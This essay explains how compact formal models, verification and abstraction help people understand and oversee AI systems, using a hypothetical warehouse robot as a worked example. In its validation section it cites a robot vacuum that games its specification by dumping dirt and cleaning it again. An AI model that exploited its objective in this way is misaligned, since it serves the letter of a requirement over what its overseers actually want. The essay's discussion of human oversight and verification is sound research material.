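# Compact formal models as a route to understanding complex AI systems

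## What a compact formal model of an AI system is

A compact formal model of an AI system is a short description of what the system does, written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. The language can be logic, a programming language or the notation for automata, which are machines with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For decades, engineers have built such models to find errors in circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Some researchers want complex AI systems to come with such a model because a computer can check it and, if it is small enough, a person can also read it to understand the system.

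A compact formal model is meant to make an AI system perspicuous, so that a person can grasp what the system does and why. "Perspicuous" is an ordinary, though rare, English adjective meaning clear and easy to understand, and a German research centre, the Center for Perspicuous Computing, applies it to software in this sense.

A formal model describes an AI program or system, much as a circuit diagram describes a radio. People who work on AI also use "model" for the program itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model as a computer program, often learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more of these programs together with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. It is simplest to call the trained program a network and keep "model" for the description.

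### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot has ten yes-or-no sensors, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of readings. One sensor detects an obstacle ahead, another detects a low battery, four are status flags, and the last four record things like whether the robot is carrying a load. The robot can either stop or go, and it has no memory, so its current readings determine what it does.

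The robot stops if there is an obstacle or the battery is low, and otherwise it goes. When all four flags are on, it does the opposite. It also stops for no visible reason in eight scattered situations where there is no obstacle, the battery is fine and at least one flag is off.

One way to write this robot down is a table with 1,024 rows. Five of them could look like this:

| Obstacle | Battery low | Four flags | Other four readings | Action |
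|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | off, on, off, off | no, yes, no, no | go |
| yes | no | off, off, on, off | yes, yes, no, no | stop |
| yes | no | on, on, on, on | no, no, no, yes | go |
| no | no | on, on, on, on | no, no, no, yes | stop |
| no | no | on, off, off, on | yes, no, yes, yes | stop |

Another way is a single line:

*stop if and only if (obstacle or battery low)*

The table and the one-line rule are both formal models because each has an unambiguous meaning. The table is right about every situation and each row is easy to read, but a person who read all of them might well not notice that obstacles matter, or that the fourth row above is part of a pattern while the last is an oddity. The one-line rule is wrong about some situations, but anyone can understand it quickly and use it.

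### Specification and verification

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For the robot, take the requirement that it never moves when there is an obstacle:

*P: in every situation, if there is an obstacle, the action is stop.*

Logicians write M ⊨ P to mean that model M satisfies property P. Verification means proving such a statement. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) explains that M may be the program itself or an abstract model of a larger system, and that the proof covers all inputs, which testing them one by one cannot do when there are very many or infinitely many. If the property fails, the attempt to prove it can instead produce a counterexample, an input for which P does not hold.

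If M is the one-line rule, P can be proved in one step. When there is an obstacle, "obstacle or battery low" is true, so the action is stop. If M is the table, a computer can check the 512 rows that have an obstacle, and it will find one like the third row above, where the flags are all on and the robot goes. So the rule satisfies P but the table does not. Since the table is exact, the robot does not satisfy P either. A proof about a model carries over to the system only if the model is related to the system in the right way.

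A property may hold in some environments and fail in others, so formal methods add a description of the environment, E, to the left-hand side: E, M ⊨ P. Wing notes that if M is the code of a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. If M is a self-driving car, E includes traffic, roads and pedestrians. In the robot example, suppose the warehouse's wiring prevents the first two flags from being on together, and let E be that fact. The robot drives at an obstacle only in rows where all four flags are on. E rules out those rows, so E, M ⊨ P holds for the full table.

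It is in this sense that Song and colleagues claim formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The guarantee no longer holds if someone rewires the warehouse. For a network that has learned from data, Wing proposes a variant, D, M ⊨ P, where D states what the verifier assumes about the data, including unseen data. She sees a difficulty here that does not arise for the robot. A property of the robot can cover all 1,024 situations, but nobody wants a vision network to work on every conceivable distribution of images, so someone has to specify the class of distributions that matters and have grounds for trusting that specification.

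### Validation

A system can pass verification and still be a bad system. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The paper notes that the result can disappoint either because φ is false in the real world, as in the rewired warehouse, or because ψ is not what people wanted. Its example of the second problem is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

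Property P has a similar weakness, because a robot that never moves satisfies it. P is a safety property, meaning that it requires that nothing bad happens, and an idle machine satisfies most such properties. One could also require the robot to go when there is no obstacle, the battery is good and the flags are not all on. This would exclude the idle robot and make the eight unexplained stops, which P allowed, count as violations.

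Deciding whether those eight stops are faults or harmless quirks is part of validation, the judgement whether a specification, and a system that meets it, is what people want. Verification answers the question "did I build the system right?", while validation answers "did I build the right system?" Russell and colleagues explain why a theorem cannot settle the second question. Proving that meeting ψ leads to desirable behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "desirable", and there is none.

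### Abstraction, and when it is sound

Tables like the robot's quickly become too large to manage. Each new sensor doubles the number of rows, and a system of n parts that run in parallel, each with m states, may have mⁿ states. The main remedy is abstraction, which means making a simpler model by merging or dropping details of a larger one.

Only some abstractions permit proofs about the original system. *Model Checking*, by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, gives the condition for this in the context of model checking, the automatic search of a system's states for violations of a specification. An abstraction here is a map from each state of the concrete system to a state of the abstract one. It must send the starting state to the starting state, and each state and its image must agree on the basic facts that the abstract model keeps. Whenever the concrete system can move from state s to state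 t, the abstract system must also be able to move from the image of s to the image of t. The abstract system can then do everything the concrete system can do, and perhaps more. Such an abstraction is sound, meaning that whatever is impossible in it is impossible in the original. Properties about every possible run therefore carry over from the abstract model to the real system, but properties about some possible run do not, because that run may exist only in the abstraction.

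The robot's one-line rule is simpler than the table, but it is not sound in this sense because it rules out moving towards an obstacle, which the robot can do. We can get a sound abstraction by sorting the 1,024 situations into four groups by obstacle and battery alone, and listing for each group every action that occurs in it. Because of the flags, all four groups contain both actions. The model therefore lists "stop or go" for every group, which is sound but can't be used to prove P.

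Even in environment E, where P is true, this four-group model allows the robot to move at an obstacle. This counterexample is spurious because the abstraction permits the move but the actual system in its actual surroundings does not. Clarke's account of model checking includes a standard repair, a loop that checks each counterexample against the concrete system and uses the spurious ones to decide where the abstraction needs more detail. Here the rows that cause the problem all have the four flags on, so the repair splits each group by whether all four flags are on, which gives eight groups. E rules out the four groups with the flags on, and the remaining groups with an obstacle contain only "stop", so P follows. Only the group containing the eight unexplained stops still does not determine the action.

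Models of the environment raise the same issue. Engineers usually make them "over-approximate", the term Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) use in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* for a model that may include more behaviours than can really occur. This causes few problems for a device driver, but Seshia and colleagues expected it to produce so many spurious bug reports for a car in rush-hour traffic that verification would be useless in practice.

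### Compactness, comprehensiveness and fidelity

People can compare models of one system on three scales.

Compactness is how short the model is, by some stated measure such as the number of states, rules, symbols or bits. A standard illustration is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that a player who follows just three rules is unbeatable. Lillicrap and Kording knew of no comparable list for Go. Compactness also depends on the language the model is written in, so the language needs stating too. Emerson gives an example from temporal logic, which describes the order of events in time. In one temporal language, a short formula can say that there is a run in which each of n events occurs at some time. Expressing the same content in a plainer language requires spelling out the possible orders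 of events, so the formula grows exponentially with n.

Comprehensiveness is how much of the system's behaviour the model covers. The one-line rule gives an action for every situation. The statement "if there is an obstacle and the first flag is off, the robot stops" covers only a quarter of them. A model that allows both actions in some situation effectively doesn't cover that situation either. Full coverage is rare outside toy examples. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture by Emerson and colleagues, judges that it is probably impossible to write a specification that describes a non-trivial system exactly.

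Fidelity is how often the model is right about the system on a stated set of inputs. The statement about the first flag is never wrong where it applies, so it has perfect fidelity but low comprehensiveness. The one-line rule covers everything but is sometimes wrong, and how often depends on the inputs. Over a month of logs from a warehouse where the four flags never come on together, the rule would fail only at the eight odd stops, if the robot ever met them. In tests with all four flags on, it would fail every time. A fidelity figure therefore means little without its set of inputs. Fidelity is also weaker than soundness, because a rule can be right 99 times in 100 and still miss the one case in which the robot hits somebody.

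### Neural networks: exact and unreadable

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, which consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function (such as replacing a negative sum with zero) and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but do not write the resulting behaviour, which is encoded in billions of weights that "no human can easily decipher".

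These weights are an exact description in the same sense as the robot's table. Anyone who has them and knows how the units connect can calculate the network's response to any input. A network of twenty units and one output unit is enough to reproduce the robot, including its quirks, and it takes 241 numbers. By that count the network is more compact than a table with 1,024 rows, but a trained one would probably be harder to read. A row of the table means something by itself, while a single weight in an ordinary network rarely does, because each unit connects to many others and most units seem, as OpenAI puts it, "to perform many distinct functions".

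Lillicrap and Kording's central argument was that understanding, at least so far, requires compactness. They wrote that researchers who have a network's weights and elementary operations "have a complete description of the network and its computations". Still, Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could say how the network tells a cat from a dog. People did understand the training program, which for an image classifier may run to fewer than 100 lines.

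Lillicrap and Kording did not claim that compactness is enough to make a network understandable. Researchers had already compressed image classifiers to around 100,000 adjustable numbers, but Lillicrap and Kording thought the results were not understandable in any meaningful sense. They thought researchers still needed an intermediate language in which a person could describe how a trained network works well enough to write it directly as a program, without training.

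## The argument that checking a system is not enough

A verifier can sometimes prove that a system is safe even though nobody understands how it works. Proponents of understandable models argue that such models are still useful when the proof is sound, because a proof settles only one narrow question, and the people who build, repair and supervise the system have others.

### What a verifier's "yes" leaves open

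Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification as a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. Given the wiring that keeps the first two flags from being on together, a verifier checking whether the warehouse robot always stops at obstacles returns "yes".

That answer does not explain why the robot stops. A rule may tie the brakes to the obstacle sensor, or 384 separate rows of the table may just happen to contain the word "stop". The difference matters to an engineer who is about to add an eleventh sensor.

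Verifying that a system meets its specification doesn't tell us whether we specified the right thing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), people who verify software often find that a correct specification is harder to write than correct code. And if an electrician changes a robot's wiring after it has been verified, the earlier result doesn't tell us what the robot will do.

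Many verifiers return more than a yes or no. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) survey the outputs of model checkers. These tools produce a counterexample when a property fails, and some produce a certificate when it holds, which is evidence that a separate program can check. Baier and colleagues argue that even a certificate gives only "knowledge that" the system meets its specification, and that understanding why it does requires knowing which events cause which others. They acknowledge in a footnote that philosophers dispute whether understanding is knowledge of causes, but set the dispute aside.

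### The Center for Perspicuous Computing

That survey came partly out of the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), which Saarland University and the Technical University of Dresden have run with several partner institutes since January 2019. CPEC argues that people are becoming less able to understand and control software as it makes more of the decisions that affect them. The centre attributes this to the fact that current systems "do not have any built-in concepts to explicate their behaviour" and pass on their results without any justification.

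The centre's remedy has two stages. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds the centre, and its public record, *TRR 248*, distinguishes explications from explanations. An explication is a mathematical structure that accounts for what the system does. It becomes an explanation when visualisation or ordinary language makes it possible for a person to follow. CPEC wants this to work while engineers design a system, while it runs, and when somebody inspects it after a malfunction. One group of projects develops the analysis, another develops ways of building systems that are easier to analyse, and a third, which includes psychologists and lawyers, studies the people who have to use the results. The first group includes a verification project whose summary describes the classical yes-or-no techniques as "often unsatisfactory in practice".

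None of this requires an explication to be short, so the robot's full table would qualify. Compactness matters at the second stage, because someone has to understand the explication.

In November 2026 the foundation approved a third and last funding period, which brings the centre's funding to the maximum of twelve years. TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) reports a new grant of about €13 million for 2027 to 2030 and around a hundred researchers. In it, Raimund Dachselt, the centre's spokesman, says people must be able to see why a system reached a decision, what will follow from it, and how they can intervene.

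### An older argument for transparency

The idea that safety requires readable systems is much older than CPEC. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI risk, collected statements of it going back to the 1970s. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* condenses them into what Muehlhauser called a common view. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and inspecting the inside as well allows further methods, including formal verification. But the most powerful AI methods tend to be the least transparent. Systems written as logical statements are easier to inspect than systems that learn from data, but fewer people use them.

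Muehlhauser thought this view suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque methods transparent. Developers have since overwhelmingly chosen neural networks, so for most current systems only the second option is still available.

He also listed three complications. First, a logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies) with 200 nodes, but it is much less clear which is more transparent when each has 100,000 parts. Second, the categories themselves may be misleading, because either formalism can in principle express the same probabilistic model. Third, some of a system's apparent transparency may come from the interface people use to inspect it. The first complication is a reason to care about compactness, since writing a system in logic does not help much if the result is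 too large.

CPEC and Baier and colleagues argue that people need to understand a system even after a successful check. This is a stronger claim than the common view that transparency is valuable mainly because it makes checking easier. John Fox, a medical AI researcher whom MIRI quotes, had already explained why in 1993. He wrote that a formal method is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions and hazards that will arise in use, and that no designer can foresee them all.

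### What an understandable model should add

If understanding is worth having after a proof, there should be jobs that it makes easier. Proponents have at least four in mind.

A system can pass a check even though its specification is missing a requirement. Baier and colleagues describe a technique called coverage, which can reveal such gaps by changing the system in one place and checking whether the property still holds. Suppose the robot's engineers have specified only that it must stop at obstacles. With the current wiring, 768 situations can occur, and 384 of them have an obstacle. If we switch the robot's action in any of those 384, the property fails. If we switch it in any of the others, the property still holds, so the specification doesn't constrain what the robot does in half of the situations. A companion technique, vacuity checking, changes the specification instead. If the obstacle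 sensor is dead, the statement "whenever the sensor reports an obstacle, the robot stops" is true, but it remains true when "stops" is replaced with "goes". This shows that the original statement is true only because the sensor never reports an obstacle.

Both techniques run automatically, without a human reader. But coverage leaves the engineers with 384 rows and no indication of what to require of them. The one-line rule is more suggestive, because anyone who reads it will see a clause about the battery that no requirement mentions. They may then ask whether a robot with a low battery should halt in the middle of an aisle rather than drive to its charger.

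Coverage also misses parts that back each other up. If a machine has two brakes and either one can stop it, disabling one leaves "the machine can stop" true, so neither brake seems to matter. Baier and colleagues report a fix based on a definition of cause by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A part counts as a cause of a property if some set of other changes leaves the property true, but changing this part as well makes it false. The machine can still stop with the second brake disabled, but not with the first disabled as well, so the first brake is a cause. A part has less responsibility the more other changes are needed, so a brake with one backup has more responsibility than a brake with five.

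A second task is predicting behaviour in new conditions. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence (2018)* calls for systems in which it is clear what factors caused an action, so that users can predict how the system would have acted in a different situation. For the robot, a slightly longer model is enough. The robot follows the one-line rule, except that it does the opposite when all four flags are on. A person who knows this can predict that, after the electrician's visit, the robot will drive at obstacles and stay still in a clear aisle whenever all four flags are on. A verifier could also find the first of these problems if somebody gave it the new wiring and ran it again. It would find the second only if somebody had required that the robot move when the way is clear. The model does not predict the eight unexplained stops.

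Locating a fault is a third. Suppose the verifier, run without the wiring assumption, returns a counterexample in which there is an obstacle ahead, the battery is fine, all four flags are on, the other four readings have certain values, and the robot goes. This counterexample lists ten readings without showing which ones cause the fault. Baier and colleagues describe a way of narrowing such lists for software with many optional features, and it works here if we treat each reading as a feature. We look for a partial list such that every situation matching it shows the fault, some change to the listed readings removes the fault, and no shorter part of the list would do. This leaves the obstacle and the four flags. The engineer can't prevent obstacles, so they should look at the code that handles the flags.

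The last job is human oversight, where somebody watches a running system and decides whether to step in. Baier and colleagues discuss a kind of early warning they call a p-cause. It is a set of partial histories of the system such that, after any of them, the probability of an error is at least p, and almost every error comes after one of them. Suppose the robot's wheels slip in 1,000 of 10,000 trips and slip a second time in 500 of those, and 400 of these 500 trips end in a collision. No collision happens without two slips. If the supervisor chooses p = 0.4, the warning comes at the first slip, which leaves more time to step in but interrupts 600 trips that would have ended well. With p = 0.8, it comes at the second slip and interrupts only 100 such trips. The supervisor can make this choice sensibly only if they know what the alarm means.

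Supervisors have made fatal mistakes when a system's state was hard to read. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and MIRI cites a report that attributes this partly to the unclear interface of the ship's Aegis missile system. The case supports the claim that oversight depends on what operators can understand, but it is weaker evidence for formal models, because a better display might have been enough. CPEC also works on displays, with projects on drone control centres and on handing control from a machine to a driver or pilot. Since 2023 another of its projects, DFG's *Perspicuity and Societal Risk*, has studied how law and design can make oversight effective. The EU's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and TU Dresden argues that such oversight requires access to a system's relevant states and the reasons for its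 decisions in a form people can understand.

### Four premises

These cases are persuasive partly because the robot is tiny and its model is given. For a complex AI system, the argument that people should have a compact formal model as well as a verifier depends on four premises:

1. A small formal model can capture the behaviour that matters.
2. Somebody, or some program, can find that model.
3. People who read the model understand it.
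4. Their understanding improves their judgement beyond what verification gives them.

The first premise depends on which details matter. Two short sentences describe the robot if we ignore the eight unexplained stops. If one of those stops blocks a fire exit, the model has to include it, and if all eight are important, the model has to list them all.

A small model may exist without anyone being able to find it, so the second premise needs support of its own. The work on causes gives some reason for caution, because explication can take a lot of computation even with a complete formal model. One measure that Baier and colleagues describe ranks a system's states by how much each affects whether a temporal property holds. It borrows the Shapley value from economics, which divides a joint profit by averaging what each partner adds over every order in which the partners could join. To compute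 the measure, a program has to solve games in which one player tries to make the property hold and the other tries to make it fail. In the worst case, the time this takes grows as an exponential of an exponential. Baier and colleagues also found, in 2021, that research on causes in probabilistic systems was still at an early stage.

People who work with formal logic have tended to take the third premise for granted. *STL (2023)*, which reports on whether people can check logical specifications, describes a strong assumption in the literature that humans can interpret systems written in logic.

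A proper test of the fourth premise would compare people who have a verifier's results with people who have the same results plus the model. An experiment that gave one group the model and the other group nothing would show only that information helps. Even in the proper test, the people with the model might do worse, for example if a neat model makes them trust the system in situations that the model leaves out.

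All four premises must also be true of the same model, so having one accurate model and a different readable one is not enough.

### Would thorough testing be enough?

Some people doubt that transparency helps. They say that if a program passes sufficiently severe tests, there is nothing more to learn from looking inside. Looking inside may even do harm, because names and comments in source code suggest what each part is supposed to do. A tester who has read them may never write the test that would have shown that a part does something else.

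The usual argument is that tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, picks one item, puts smaller items on one side and larger items on the other, and repeats this on each side. Sorting a million items in random order takes roughly 28 million comparisons, but some orderings take about 500 billion. A thousand random tests would almost certainly miss these orderings, but an attacker who reads the code can construct one and use it to stall a server.

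A defender of testing can answer that no competent tester would use only random lists, but this answer is more convincing for quicksort than for AI systems. The simplest version of quicksort fails on a list that is already in order, which is one of the first things anybody would try. For AI systems, the Future of Life Institute judged in 2017 that the range of inputs was too large to test representatively, let alone exhaustively. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems (2025)* takes a similar view of deep neural networks, where a small change to the input can change the output chaotically. It adds that opacity makes failures harder to diagnose and can leave military commanders unwilling to trust a system's recommendations.

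This reply shows that testing a system from outside is not sufficient. It is a weaker argument that humans need to understand the system, because a program can also search the inside for bad inputs, without being misled by a comment. Having a team write its tests before seeing the model would partly address the worry about suggestion.

### Gaps between the proof and the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs by generating random inputs and checking that stated properties hold. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk he gave in a personal capacity, distinguishes four levels: properties that should always hold, a specification of what the system does, an implementation that does it, and reality. Every formal method has trouble with the gaps between these levels. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside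 other methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

His first objection is that even a network with a few billion weights, which counts as small, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers does not help, because real networks have numerical bugs that a proof about idealised numbers would miss.

The second objection is that a formal model of the world may not match reality. Under one proposal, guaranteed safe AI, a verifier would prove a system safe relative to such a model. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence is harmless to humans. Biologists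 do not know what all of the DNA in the human body does, so nobody could write the specification, let alone prove that a sequence meets it.

He favours using AI to write conventional software that comes with proofs, but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety. Learned systems will still do some tasks better than explicit programs, and people will use them. Even a system that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries that action out.

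Proponents of understandable models can accept most of this. If problems come from the gap between a specification and reality, someone has to compare the two, which is easier when both are readable. Asking what could go wrong also requires some idea of how the system behaves, which a compact model could provide. But Hatfield-Dodds's objections also apply to compact models. A compact model may not match the implementation, and a readable model that is wrong about the network could be worse than none. If tools cannot reason about billions of weights, it will be hard to show that the model matches well.

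### Can people rely on a proof they do not understand?

People routinely rely on calculations that they have not followed. A proof that a computer has checked seems to deserve at least as much trust, especially if it comes with a certificate that a second, simpler program can check. On this view, human understanding is useful but not necessary. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity (2026)* gives another reason to use certificates. It proves that no single fixed verifier can certify every case in which a system complies with a policy, once the cases are complex enough, and concludes that each case should carry its own proof. No one needs to read these proofs, and few people would want to, since the Future of Life Institute already described the proofs for software of practical size as unwieldy.

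*Accountable partial understanding (2026)* contains a good answer to this argument. A proof depends on a property, a model, some assumptions and abstractions, and a correspondence between the formal description and the system that people run. A checker can confirm that each step follows from the one before, but not that the property is the right one or that the assumptions hold. The paper also supports using AI tools to draft specifications and proofs, provided that people can inspect the evidence independently, because a generated assertion still has to be verified.

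People can leave the proof to a machine, but they still need to understand what it proves. This is an argument for readable specifications and assumptions, but not for a readable model of the network. Someone could carefully study the property and the description of the warehouse, have a machine check the proof, and never learn anything about how the robot chooses its actions. To show that this person is missing something important, proponents have to rely on the other tasks: predicting what the robot will do when an assumption fails, finding the cause when it goes wrong, and knowing when to intervene.

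## The trade-off between compactness and comprehensiveness

A model used to predict, repair or supervise a system must be short enough for a person to read and must cover the situation in question. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal wrote that making an explanation easy to understand almost always conflicts with keeping it faithful to the system. They argued that a complete trace of a deep network's prediction would be far too complex to understand, and that any simplification makes it less faithful.

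Some descriptions can be shortened without losing anything. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print 2,500 repetitions of 0001, but the shortest program that prints a sequence of coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the sequence. The warehouse robot's table lies between these extremes. It contains 10,240 readings, ten for each of the 1,024 situations, but a rule with 86 conditions gives exactly the same actions. A much shorter rule would have to leave something out.

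### Four ways to shorten a model

One way to make a compact model more reliable is to have it cover fewer inputs. The rule "stop if and only if obstacle or battery low" is right in 93.0% of all situations. The warehouse's wiring allows only 768 situations, because it keeps the four flags from all being on at once, and the rule is right in at least 760 of those, or 99.0%. Restricting the rule to these situations doesn't make it any longer, but someone has to notice when the system enters a situation the model doesn't cover.

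We can also predict less about each output. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured the effect of doing this for a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. A standard tool had given each word a score between −1 and 1 for its contribution to the verdict, and in one review "memorable" scored 0.48. A rule based on this score, that words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.48 and 1, was right for only 3.1% of the words it covered. When Zhou and colleagues widened the range to run from −0.01 to 1, the rule was right 90.4% of the time, but it gave the reader very little information, because about 71% of all words would have met that prediction by chance.

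A third option is to tolerate errors, as we do when we apply the two-condition rule everywhere. The rule gives a definite answer in every situation, but 72 of those answers are wrong, and the reader can't tell from the rule which ones.

Finally, we can merge internal states. The robot has no memory, so suppose a later version counts wheel slips from 0 to 100 and drives at half speed from the third slip on. A full model has 101 states. Merging all the states from 3 upwards leaves four states and loses no information about how the robot drives, since it drives at half speed in all of them. If we also merge 0, 1 and 2, only "full speed" and "half speed" remain, and we can no longer use the model to predict which slip will slow the robot down. We can have the model allow both outcomes after each slip, which makes its predictions vague, or only the more likely one, which makes them sometimes wrong.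 An error about the current state can also make later predictions wrong.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, have studied this kind of merging closely. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats merging as lossy compression and gives an algorithm that balances compression of the states against the agent's performance. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) splits an agent's loss of reward into a part due to incomplete learning and a part due to merging, and bounds the second part using a distance between states that reflects how differently they behave. In tasks small enough to list every state, agents performed almost optimally even after heavy compression. But reward is a narrow measure of what a model loses, because two states that earn the same reward can look very different to a supervisor.

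### The trade-off as a formula

If we allow errors, a simple formula expresses the trade-off. Choose the model M that minimises

*L(M) + λ · E(M)*

where L(M) is the model's length, E(M) is the cost of its errors, and λ is a weight that sets how much extra length is worth accepting to avoid one unit of error. For the robot, let L be the number of conditions and E the number of situations in which the model is wrong.

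The two-condition rule is wrong in the 64 situations where all four flags are on, and at the eight unexplained stops. Adding the four flags as conditions corrects the 64. Each unexplained stop then takes ten conditions to write out in full, so the exact rule has 6 + 80 = 86. (A careful editor could cut this to 70. With the same flags, the robot would stop for an obstacle or a low battery anyway, so the conditions that exclude those two are redundant.)

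| Model | Conditions | Situations right | Best of the four when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 744 (72.7%) | below 0.0096 |
| Stop if and only if obstacle or battery low | 2 | 952 (93.0%) | 0.0096 to 0.0625 |
| The same, but the opposite when all four flags are on | 6 | 1,016 (99.2%) | 0.0625 to 10 |
| The same, with the eight odd stops written out | 86 | 1,024 (100%) | above 10 |

Adding four conditions removes 64 errors, but adding 80 more conditions removes only eight more. The six-condition rule is therefore the best choice over a wide range of weights. The formula counts all errors equally unless we give some of them a larger penalty.

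The sum comes from minimum description length, a principle for choosing between hypotheses, which Jorma Rissanen began developing in 1978. In Grünwald's account of its simplest version, the best hypothesis H for data D minimises L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data using the hypothesis. For example, we can compress a table of drop heights and fall times by writing down Newton's law, the heights, and only the small deviations from the times the law predicts.

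For the robot, the data are its 1,024 actions, which take 1,024 bits to list. Suppose a condition takes five bits. An exception takes ten, because ten yes-or-no readings identify a situation. The two-condition rule with its 72 exceptions then takes 10 + 720 = 730 bits. The six-condition rule with eight exceptions takes 30 + 80 = 110, and the 86-condition rule takes 430. Measuring both terms in bits also sets the weight λ to 2, because an error takes as many bits as two conditions.

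*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, applies a similar sum to a small logic circuit. The circuit's eight inputs feed two halves joined by a final OR gate. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise without an explanation. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the final gate adds one bit of explanation and brings the total down to 107.25. Noticing a pattern in the NOT gates adds another 15 bits and lowers the total only to 107.17. Noticing a matching pattern in the AND and OR gates adds seven more bits, but it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. The output therefore has to be "true", and the total falls to 23.

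A search that adds one observation at a time could easily have stopped at the NOT gates, where 15 bits brought almost no improvement. The robot's flags could stop such a search in the same way, because a rule that mentions only three of them corrects 64 situations but introduces errors in about as many others.

### Fixing the error or fixing the length

A reader can set a maximum error and ask for the shortest model that stays within it, instead of choosing a weight. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory applies this approach to signals, finding the fewest bits needed to reconstruct a signal within a given average distortion. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) start from the minimum description length sum and then replace it with a limit on error. They reason that noisy measurements leave the truth uncertain, while a trained network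 is available in full. A good model of falling objects should ignore small errors in the stopwatch, but a model of a network does not have the same reason to ignore odd behaviour, which is part of what the network does.

A model of the robot needs two conditions to reach at least 90% fidelity and six to reach 99%. Fidelity of 99.5% allows only five errors, so the model must spell out three odd stops, which brings the total to 36 conditions. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that the same theory gives a lower bound on the length of any explanation with a given error.

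One can also fix the length and accept the resulting error. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) limits complexity, measured for example by the number of rules, and counts a model under that limit as an explanation if it has high fidelity on a chosen region of inputs. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that human readers impose such a limit because too much information overwhelms them. He concludes that explanations must lose more detail as networks grow.

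A larger network needs a longer explanation if the explanation has to account for every weight, but a model of its behaviour doesn't have to be longer. A network with a million units could control the warehouse robot exactly as a network with twenty does, and the six-condition rule would be just as accurate. A behavioural model has to grow when the behaviour is less regular. Larger networks often do behave less regularly, because people build them to handle more kinds of input, but the number of weights alone doesn't determine how regular the behaviour is.

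All these versions depend on how we measure length and error. Grünwald warns that the choice between hypotheses can become arbitrary, because their length varies with the language used to describe them. For example, if the robot's engineers have a single word for "all four flags on", the six-condition rule has only three conditions. Gauderis and colleagues therefore separate the length needed to describe a network's parts and connections from the length needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has. A change that reduces the first can increase the second.

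It also matters what a short description describes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for short descriptions of the weights that a network uses on a given input, but acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, which is what people want to understand.

Error is also hard to define, because two models can agree on nearly every input and still react differently when an input changes slightly. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) measures this difference by comparing the models' gradients, which describe how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. It warns that explanations from a simpler substitute can differ from those of the original by an arbitrarily large amount.

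### How an accurate model can give a false guarantee

The two-condition rule satisfies property P, that the robot never moves when there is an obstacle. The robot itself breaks P in the 32 situations with an obstacle and all four flags on, so the guarantee does not hold for the robot even though the rule's fidelity is 93.0%.

A figure of 99.2% is not enough either. The six-condition rule reveals those 32 situations, but it also wrongly implies that the robot always moves when there is no obstacle, the battery is fine and at least one flag is off. The eight odd stops are exceptions.

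A sound model avoids false guarantees by leaving some cases open. For example:

*With an obstacle and not all four flags on, the robot stops.*

This is always true, but it settles only 480 of the 1,024 situations. In the other 544, the reader has to assume that the robot could do either.

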